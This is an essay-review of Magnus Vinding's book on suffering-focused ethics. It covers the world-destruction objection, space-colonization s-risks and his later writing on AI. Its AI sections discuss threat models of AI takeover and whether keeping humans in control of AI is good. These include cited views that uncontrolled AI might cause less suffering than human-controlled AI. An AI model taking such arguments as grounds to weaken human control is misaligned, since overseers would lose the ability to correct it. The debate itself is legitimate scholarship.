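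Many people would hesitate, but they can have a reason for treating the two buttons differently. Declining to create a world wrongs nobody, whereas ending one kills billions of people who want to live. Vinding agrees that the two acts aren't equivalent, so the comparison supports his argument less than he needs. He is also committed to more than a reluctance to create a world, since at the end of chapter 4 he accepts that it would have been better if the world had never existed, and says that the fault lies with the world and not with his principle.

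### A duty not to kill

A pluralist can give priority to reducing suffering and still forbid killing. Vinding cites Jamie Mayerfeld, who thinks that no amount of bliss can justify allowing one being to be tortured for life, but who is still "sure that it is wrong to seek the destruction of sentient life". Clark Wolf holds that a duty not to kill may override the duty to relieve suffering, and that policy makers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, compares the Buddhist to an oncologist, who does not cure cancer by killing the patient.

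This answer fully defends the core claim against the objection. Someone can put reducing suffering first all their life and still refuse to kill for it, much as a doctor can put health first without stealing organs.

It doesn't work for the stronger claim that minimizing extreme suffering matters more than anything else. On that claim, there can still be a duty not to kill, but it must give way whenever killing would prevent more extreme suffering. Vinding treats liberty this way in section 8.3. He says his view is compatible with valuing liberty for its own sake. But in a note he imagines that we could increase liberty on one planet, for people who don't suffer without it, and that doing so would add extreme suffering to another planet. He thinks we should not, because reducing extreme suffering takes precedence over liberty. If the duty not to kill has the same rank as liberty, it doesn't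 rule out pressing the button.

A reader could instead adopt Mayerfeld's view that no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering, but that a duty not to kill sometimes does. This would keep most of what chapter 4 argues for, since the chapter mainly compares suffering with happiness, though the reader would have to give up the words "more than anything else".

### Why an attempt would backfire

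Vinding therefore has to rely on practical arguments for the stronger claim, and he has good ones. Nobody has such a button, and an attempt to destroy the world would probably fail, leaving society less stable, less cooperative and less compassionate toward those who suffer. Even a successful attempt might not help, because another species or a civilization from elsewhere could later spread through our part of the universe and cause more suffering than we would have.

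Vinding adds that we tend to think in proportions, so we are more eager to help ten people out of twenty than ten out of a hundred. This makes ending all suffering sound better than it is. Suppose one future contains a million victims of extreme suffering and another contains a trillion. Preventing all the suffering in the first spares a million victims, while preventing one percent in the second spares ten billion. Someone who wants to minimize suffering should therefore worry most about the worst futures, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, and should not alienate the people who could help.

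Knutsson reviews the available means of ending the world. Nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and even a pathogen would be extremely difficult to use. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches humans across a wide range of areas, is one of the likelier causes of human extinction. But it could also create vastly more sentient beings as it spread beyond Earth, which is a reason for a negative utilitarian not to use it. Knutsson also lists opposing considerations, such as the suffering humans might spread through space if they survive.

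Because attempts to end the world look so harmful in expectation, Vinding concludes that even someone who cares only about minimizing suffering should probably adopt a firm rule against them. Knutsson, who is sympathetic to suffering-focused views, explains why such a rule doesn't answer the theoretical objection. A person may do best by following a rule against killing everyone even if killing everyone would be the right act in some case. The best rule may also differ from person to person, and a president or dictator might do better by staying open to exceptions. And if it is ever right to calculate the consequences instead of just following a rule, it is surely right when the stakes are this high.

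The rule is still excellent advice. Anyone who believes they have found the exception is far more likely to have made a mistake, and the mistake would be irreversible. But the practical arguments don't answer the objection that killing everyone would be wrong even if it worked. They explain why Vinding's followers are not dangerous, which matters a good deal, but they also imply that a reliable button would change the verdict.

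### Classical utilitarians have buttons too

Vinding also argues that classical utilitarians are not entitled to raise this objection. Suppose a button would put every being in this world through years of the worst possible torture, destroy the world and then create a new one with enough pleasure to make up for it. Classical utilitarianism implies that we must press it.

Knutsson develops the comparison more carefully. In 1984, Dale Jamieson described the objection that a utilitarian cannot oppose painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people take their place. Philosophers have mostly ignored this argument since, but they still cite the one against negative utilitarianism. The table below lists cases in which someone could kill everyone painlessly. The verdicts for the two utilitarian theories follow from Knutsson's definitions, and the last column applies Vinding's stronger claim to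 the same cases.

| Case | Negative utilitarianism | Classical utilitarianism | Vinding's stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth as it is, with no replacements | Right | Right only if the future holds more suffering than happiness | Right if it reduces extreme suffering overall |
| A paradise with a little mild suffering, with no replacements | Right | Wrong | No reason to kill |
| Earth as it is, with replacements who have slightly more well-being in total | Right if the replacements suffer less | Right | No reason to kill unless the replacements have less extreme suffering |
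| A paradise without suffering, with slightly happier replacements | Allowed if the replacements don't suffer | Right | No reason to kill |

Knutsson thinks that killing to prevent something terrible is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. We accept it when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing people to make room for happier ones lacks this justification. This is partly persuasive, but the vet ends one animal's pain, whereas the button also kills everyone whose life is going well. A classical utilitarian can add that replacement, unlike elimination, leaves a world full of good lives.

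Knutsson concludes only that the world destruction objection gives no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, and he seems right. Someone who rejects both theories because they think people have a right not to be killed will find no reassurance in his argument.

Few philosophers seem to have answered Knutsson in print. In *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), Häyry tries to remove the duty to end all life by basing negative utilitarianism on needs rather than on pleasure and pain. This helps only if being killed frustrates a need. Otherwise, ending all life would still be the surest way to end all frustration.

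### Whether death is good

The same problem arises for individual deaths. Ord argues that if most lives contain more bad than good, then other things being equal it would be good if someone murdered your mother, and the best healthcare system would be the one that saved the fewest lives. He doubts that her family's grief could change this conclusion, partly because they would grieve almost as much if she died later.

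Vinding replies in section 8.2 that early death is generally very bad even for someone who cares only about minimizing suffering. Early deaths seem to cause the worst grief. In one study, parents who had lost a child an average of 18 years earlier still had more symptoms of depression and more health problems than other parents. A person who dies early also loses the chance to help others, and more wild animals may live and suffer in that person's place.

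Anyone who holds only the core claim can say more simply that death is bad because it takes away a person's life and plans. The stronger claim implies that the badness of death depends mostly on its effects on others, and Vinding concedes that, considered in isolation, going on living is bad for a person because it carries a risk of extreme suffering. He is probably right that the effects on others nearly always matter more, but they don't include the dead person's own loss, which most of us think is the worst thing about a death. Classical utilitarians have a milder version of this problem. Vinding points out that their theory implies it would be right, other things being equal, to kill a hermit who suffers more than he enjoys life but badly wants to go on living.

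### Are we biased against taking suffering seriously?

In chapter 7, Vinding suggests that much of the resistance to his view comes from bias. Agony is painful to think about, so we avoid thinking about it and then find it easy to believe that something must make up for it. We react strongly to unusual disasters but hardly notice that 5.4 million children under five die every year. We blame ourselves less for suffering we fail to prevent than for suffering we cause. Some people protect their belief in a just world by thinking less of victims they cannot help. In one experiment, people who watched an actor apparently receive painful electric shocks and could not intervene came to think worse of the victim.

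The chapter is most convincing about plain mistakes of fact. In one survey, 58 percent of American adults believed most farmed animals are treated well, although 99 percent of these animals live on factory farms. People also rate their well-being higher when asked about it in general than when they report it day by day. Other evidence is much weaker. In a pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, students' phones vibrated at random times, and 72 percent of the time the students said they would not relive the moment just before. Metzinger himself says the result cannot count as significant, and a student might decline to relive a moment because it was dull.

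The bias most relevant to the button is what Metzinger calls existence bias, our readiness to do almost anything to stay alive. Vinding reasons that if there were truths unfriendly to life, natural selection would have removed most of the creatures able to accept them. Our horror at the button might therefore be poor evidence that pressing it is wrong. But the same reasoning applies to pain. An animal in danger does better if agony drives out every other concern, so we would expect agony to feel more important than anything else whether or not it is. If evolution gives us reason to doubt our attachment to existence, it also gives us reason to doubt the judgments that chapter 4 relies on.

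Our poor grasp of large numbers can also work in Vinding's favor. When we imagine one person being tortured for the pleasure of billions, we can picture the victim but not the billions. Ord asks whether a year of good in the lives of everyone on Earth could outweigh Auschwitz, and he distrusts his own intuitions about this because he finds it hard to feel any difference between a million people and a billion.

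In section 7.15, Vinding also considers biases that favor suffering-focused views. He grants that people who already put suffering first may seek out evidence that confirms their view and conform to like-minded friends, though he thinks this is rarer because so few people hold the view. He argues that wishful thinking only biases people against the view, since hardly anyone *wants* extreme suffering to matter most. That is true of most people, but someone who has built a career on reducing suffering may well want to believe that nothing is more important. The chapter gives even classical utilitarians good reasons to do more about suffering, but it offers little support for the claim that no happiness could outweigh it.

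### How readers received the book

A reader on a forum for effective altruists reviewed the first eight chapters. The reader learned a lot from them but felt Vinding was persuading more than explaining. The reader also thought Vinding conceded little to opposing views and retreated to a less demanding position whenever an argument ran into trouble. Vinding asked for an example of such a retreat. The reader went back to the book, couldn't find one and withdrew that complaint, but still thought Vinding had listed opposing views without really exploring them.

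Withdrawing the complaint was fair, because Vinding doesn't abandon the stronger claim in chapter 8. The impression is understandable, though, because in his answers about world destruction, death and liberty he always points out that the core claim is compatible with valuing other things. A reader who doesn't keep the two claims apart may think this defends the stronger claim too.

Vinding also replied that most of the biases in chapter 7 keep people from giving suffering the priority that their existing values require. This is a better way to read the chapter than as an explanation of why people reject his ethics. Another online reviewer, who already shared most of Vinding's views, accepted his conclusions but was not convinced by the arguments for them in the chapter on moral realism.

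Four writers whose work Vinding draws on endorsed the book. Mayerfeld wrote that it "could be the most important book you will ever read", and Metzinger praised Vinding for breaking a taboo. David Pearce, who advocates using biotechnology to abolish suffering, called the case compelling. Jonathan Leighton, founder of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, recommended the book for its careful analysis and its review of existing arguments. All four were already sympathetic to the cause, so their praise is little evidence of how an opponent would judge the book. Academics seem to have written very little about it. Knutsson's paper, which came out the year before the book, cites an earlier essay by Vinding.

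## What the book recommends, and Vinding's later work on AI and politics

Part II of the book, chapters 9 to 18, is about how to reduce suffering in practice. Vinding expects most of his advice to suit anyone who prioritizes reducing suffering, including readers who accept the core claim but not the stronger one.

### Acting when we know very little

Vinding begins with how little we know about the long-run effects of our actions, and how easily we forget this. He argues that we forget it more easily when a problem feels urgent. For our ancestors, an urgent problem was usually something like a predator, which required action rather than thought. In one study he cites, people agreed that the weaker of two plausible explanations deserved some weight, but then ignored it when they made predictions. Someone who settles on a favorite cause may forget the alternatives in the same way. He therefore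 thinks research into priorities may be the best thing people can do at present.

The rest of his advice is surprisingly conventional. He says people who want to reduce suffering should be honest, obey reasonably just laws and avoid aggression, even when a calculation seems to favor an exception. Researchers have found that we trust people who follow firm moral rules more than people who calculate case by case. Jamie Mayerfeld also points out that people who allow themselves exceptions tend to find them when it suits them.

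Chapter 10 is about cooperation. For example, a Republican and a Democrat who each plan to give $1,000 to their own party could instead give the money to a charity they both like. The charity would get $2,000, and each donor's opposing party would get $1,000 less. Vinding thinks people with different moral views can often gain from bargains like this, though he warns that onlookers may distrust anyone who seems willing to trade away a principle.

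He also thinks that most of the suffering we can influence lies beyond the next few decades, but that people can overstate this. He says that if humanity, including any machine descendants, had a 0.1 percent chance of going extinct each year, virtually all the suffering we can influence would lie within the next 1,000 to 10,000 years. This holds only if yearly suffering doesn't grow too much, but in chapter 14 he says that space could hold more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth. If yearly suffering grew ten-million-fold, the expected yearly suffering 10,000 years from now would still be about 450 times today's level, even though humanity would have only about a 0.0045 percent chance of lasting that long.

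### Spreading concern for suffering

Vinding's preferred strategy is to make people care more about suffering. He thinks this is useful in almost any future because people who care about suffering can change course as they learn more, whereas someone who campaigns for a particular climate policy may later learn that it does harm. He also thinks much of the work is to help people act on values they already hold.

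One objection is that promoting your own values is uncooperative, because whatever your side gains another side loses. Vinding replies, following John Stuart Mill, that we all have an interest in hearing the best arguments for views we reject. This is a good defense of open argument, but a classical utilitarian still loses something when a donor switches to Vinding's cause.

A more awkward problem is that, as Vinding himself observes, many people who focus on reducing suffering hold dangerously naive views, for example about the importance of cooperation. If he is right, spreading concern for suffering is safe only if the case for prudence spreads with it. That is presumably why he spends two chapters on prudence and cooperation before recommending that people spread this concern.

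He applies the same thinking to donations. One charity evaluator estimates that $1,000 given to the best animal charities spares more than 4,000 animals from life on a factory farm. Vinding treats the figure with caution but thinks the benefit is enormous even if the estimate is ten times too high. He would still rather fund research and work that raises concern for all suffering. The organizations he names include the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose parent organization partly funded the book, and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which he founded with Tobias Baumann. He discloses both connections.

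### Animals and future minds

More than 99.99 percent of vertebrates are not human, so anyone who wants to reduce all suffering has to think mostly about animals. Vinding argues that species has no moral importance in itself. If we say that animals matter less because they reason less well, we have to explain why we don't say the same of humans with severe cognitive disabilities. He concludes that equal suffering deserves equal weight, whoever feels it.

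This leads him to consider wild animals, who he thinks account for most of the suffering on Earth. People have vaccinated some against disease, but nobody yet knows how to help them on a large scale, so he mainly recommends research. For farmed animals, he prefers changing laws and institutions to changing individual diets. He cites a 2017 survey in which almost half of Americans seemed to support banning factory farms and slaughterhouses. Since most Americans eat meat, many of those respondents were probably agreeing with a sentiment rather than supporting a law that would deprive them of meat.

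Vinding still thinks that people should avoid animal products, partly because eating animals biases our judgment about them. We wouldn't trust a Dutch person who regularly ate Germans to sit on the board of a charity for Germans.

Concern for animals can also backfire. Many people think wild animals' lives are good overall. If they came to care more about animals, they might want to create more of them. Vinding therefore puts concern for suffering ahead of extending concern to more kinds of beings.

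### Engineering suffering away

Chapter 13 is about David Pearce's project of using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Vinding takes the idea seriously. He describes Jo Cameron, a woman who apparently feels neither physical nor mental pain because of mutations affecting two genes, and who is reportedly unusually kind. Her case suggests that a person can live without suffering and still care about others.

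But Vinding doesn't think we should make abolishing human suffering our main aim now. Pearce himself says the main obstacle is our values, not our technology. People who have suffered also tend to be more sympathetic, and humans are the only beings who can reduce suffering systematically. Vinding sees a great danger in making such powerful beings unable to feel what they are supposed to prevent. The evidence for this worry is modest, since we can infer little about people engineered to be compassionate from a correlation between childhood trauma and empathy.

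His other, stronger argument is that preventing suffering from multiplying beyond Earth could matter far more than ending all suffering on Earth. He uses a similar argument against trying to end the world.

### Why space colonization worries him

In chapter 14, Vinding argues that only two conditions need to hold for an s-risk to come true: we colonize space on a large scale, and the people or machines that do it care too little about suffering. He finds neither far-fetched, since there are already serious projects to settle Mars, and factory farming shows how much suffering humans will cause for economic gain.

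S-risks could also arise in many ways, for example if settlers took factory farming with them, if environmentalists spread wildlife to other planets, or if colonies went to war. Each may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens could be fairly high. With ten independent possibilities of 2 percent each, it would be about 18 percent. But these possibilities aren't independent, because they share his two conditions. For example, none of them happens without large-scale colonization. He claims only that the overall probability isn't negligible, which is enough for his argument if enough suffering is at stake.

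The amount of future suffering could be very large even if nearly everything goes well. Vinding's introduction gives the example of 10³² people, of whom only one in a hundred million lives in extreme suffering. On Earth today, that share would be about 80 people, and we would consider it a miracle. In the imagined future, it is 10²⁴ people, roughly ten trillion times as many as all the humans who have ever lived. Reducing the share by just a tenth would spare 10²³ of them.

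Vinding calls the question of whether anything could justify this the "astronomical atrocity problem". He points out that one can answer no without believing that any single moment of agony outweighs all happiness. Someone might think that additional happiness matters less and less as the total grows, while additional suffering does not. Or they might think that no happiness can make up for suffering beyond some enormous total, such as the lifelong agony of 10²⁰ beings. The imagined future contains 10,000 times that much suffering. But the first view implies that your happiness matters less because strangers in another galaxy are happy too, and the second needs a cutoff that is hard to justify.

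People who reject these views may still have reason to avoid space colonization. The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the author Phil Torres argue that it would probably lead to permanent insecurity and war, and Deudney thinks it would make human extinction more likely.

Vinding nevertheless warns against opposing space colonization dogmatically. If it is going to happen anyway, persuading only the most compassionate people to stay home would leave it to less compassionate people.

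### Is it easier to avoid dystopia than to build utopia?

Vinding thinks so, partly because suffering is easier to bring about than happiness. Building a utopia requires much control over the future, whereas avoiding dystopia only requires steering away from broad classes of bad outcomes. He also expects the first efforts to achieve a lot, because hardly anyone works on the problem.

But if there are many more ways for things to go badly than well, bad outcomes are a danger. It doesn't follow that we can prevent them with little effort. Prevention may even be harder, because if s-risks can arise in many unrelated ways, blocking one leaves the rest. This is a good reason to prefer, as Vinding does, general measures such as research, cooperation and concern for suffering, which could help against many s-risks at once. Having so many possible causes also makes it hard to tell whether those measures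 are working.

The online reviewer who was unconvinced by the chapter on moral realism liked this chapter better, but asked why we don't already live in a dystopia if dystopia is so much easier to reach. History has brought wars and genocides, but also modern medicine, books and the internet. The reviewer later became less sure that the world is improving. These examples of progress also concern only humans. Vinding's case depends heavily on animals on factory farms, whose number has grown enormously. Anyone who counts their suffering can't assume that the world is improving overall.

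The reviewer's second and more interesting objection is that space colonization might reduce suffering overall, even if it carried a serious risk of creating more. If there is life elsewhere, it may be suffering on a far larger scale than anything on Earth, and only a civilization that travels through space could help.

Vinding sent the reviewer further reading on the question, and parts of his chapter suggest an answer. Colonizers would relieve suffering elsewhere only if they cared about it and knew how to help. If they care too little, which is one of his two conditions for an s-risk, they will add their own victims to those already there. The possibility of suffering aliens is therefore a reason to improve our values before we expand, rather than to expand with the ones we have now. It may also be a reason not to rule out expansion forever.

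### Where artificial intelligence comes in

Vinding discusses AI only briefly in the book. In chapter 11, he warns that minds running on future hardware could become the most numerous of all, with no faces or screams to arouse our sympathy. In chapter 12, he doubts that a few AI systems will determine the future, since he expects such systems to be many and diverse. In a note to chapter 14, he grants that AI could drive humanity extinct and then cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

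Vinding had already explained his doubts in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024). In an excerpt from the book, *When Machines Improve Machines*, he argues that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can, because better machines depend on progress throughout the economy.

His most detailed discussion is a reply to Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Gloor argues that an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass us. Unless we gave it the right values, it would be indifferent to our welfare. Resources are useful for almost any goal, so it would probably spread through space to get them. It might create suffering minds in the process, for example as workers or in simulations of evolution.

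In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vinding objects that Gloor sometimes uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in general and sometimes to mean cognitive ability. A machine could be far better than us at thinking and still have to wait for mines, factories and power plants. We already use our best machines to design better ones, and this hasn't caused runaway growth. Vinding concludes that Gloor's argument gives no reason to put the chance of an AI overpowering civilization above about one in a thousand.

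He also uses chess to argue that people may be closer to the limits of ability than we think. A beginner has a rating of about 800, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and perfect play is estimated at around 3,600. The best player is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But under the rating formula, a player rated about 700 points below an opponent scores fewer than two points in a hundred games, so being that close to the limit would give people little protection in a contest for control of the world.

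Vinding's best point is that an astronomical catastrophe doesn't require an AI that escapes our control, because human colonizers could also create suffering workers, run cruel simulations and fight wars. Keeping humans in charge therefore doesn't prevent s-risks if those humans care too little about suffering. In 2018, Vinding also thought that humans were much more likely than a rogue AI to colonize space. That comparison depends on his low estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, but his point about human-caused s-risks doesn't.

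In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding criticizes people who speak as if losing control of AI were simply bad and keeping control simply good. He cites Brian Tomasik, a fellow advocate of reducing suffering, who gives only a 52 percent chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Vinding doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause in AI development, but he doubts it is among the best ways to reduce future suffering.

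In the same essay he says preventing horrific futures is about equally urgent whether AI or humans are in control. This gives AI takeover more prominence than the 2018 essay did, although he could still think it less likely. He also lists worst-case AI safety, which aims to keep AI failures from causing vast suffering, among the more promising alternatives to a pause. In the 2020 book he had worried that efforts to influence future technologies directly would be wasted, because we don't know what those technologies will look like.

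### How his forecasts have fared

Some of what Vinding wrote about AI is now out of date. In 2018, he listed meaningful conversation and learning fast from a few examples among things computers could not do. He also suggested that people would move into new jobs that required abilities machines might take many centuries to acquire. As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

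In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, written around 2021, Vinding noted that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped growing rapidly after 2018. Growth resumed, and today's largest runs use far more.

Other predictions have done better. The world economy hasn't exploded, and several companies have models of similar ability, which fits his expectation that no single system would get far ahead of the rest. But his argument that machines have long helped to improve machines without causing an explosion is weaker than it was. In 2018 that help was mostly calculation and simulation. Now AI writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, so the past is a poorer guide. Factories and power plants may still slow everything down, as he argued, but that now depends on how strong the remaining bottlenecks are and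 no longer follows from the fact that we have always used machines to build machines.

### From ethics to politics

In the 2020 book, Vinding already hoped for a political movement to reduce suffering, and suggested in a note that founding a party might be promising. He also wanted fair, transparent and stable institutions, because they make people more trustworthy and cooperation easier. Cooperation matters for s-risks because rivals who can't trust each other may end up in an arms race that nobody wants.

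In his 2022 book *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding divides political thinking into two steps, first deciding which values politics should serve and then using evidence to find out which policies serve them best. He takes reducing suffering as his main aim and applies this method to questions about liberty, equality, democracy and the treatment of animals.

Separating the steps helps people see what they disagree about. Two people who argue over a ban on factory farming may disagree about how much a pig's suffering matters, or only about whether the ban would work. But the steps are hard to keep apart in practice. Vinding observes in the 2020 book that people use factual beliefs to show loyalty to their group, so a dispute that seems to be about evidence can actually be about allegiance.

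In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding argues that even if AI comes to dominate the future, it may do so gradually and through many systems. Trying to influence one system in advance would then be risky because we might pick the wrong one, whereas laws, institutions and shared values could affect many systems at once. He considers improving values and institutions, and building up money and a movement for later use, among the most promising options. This is largely the strategy he recommended in 2020. It suits a slow transition much better than a fast one, because money saved for later is of little use if the decisive choices are made before it is spent.
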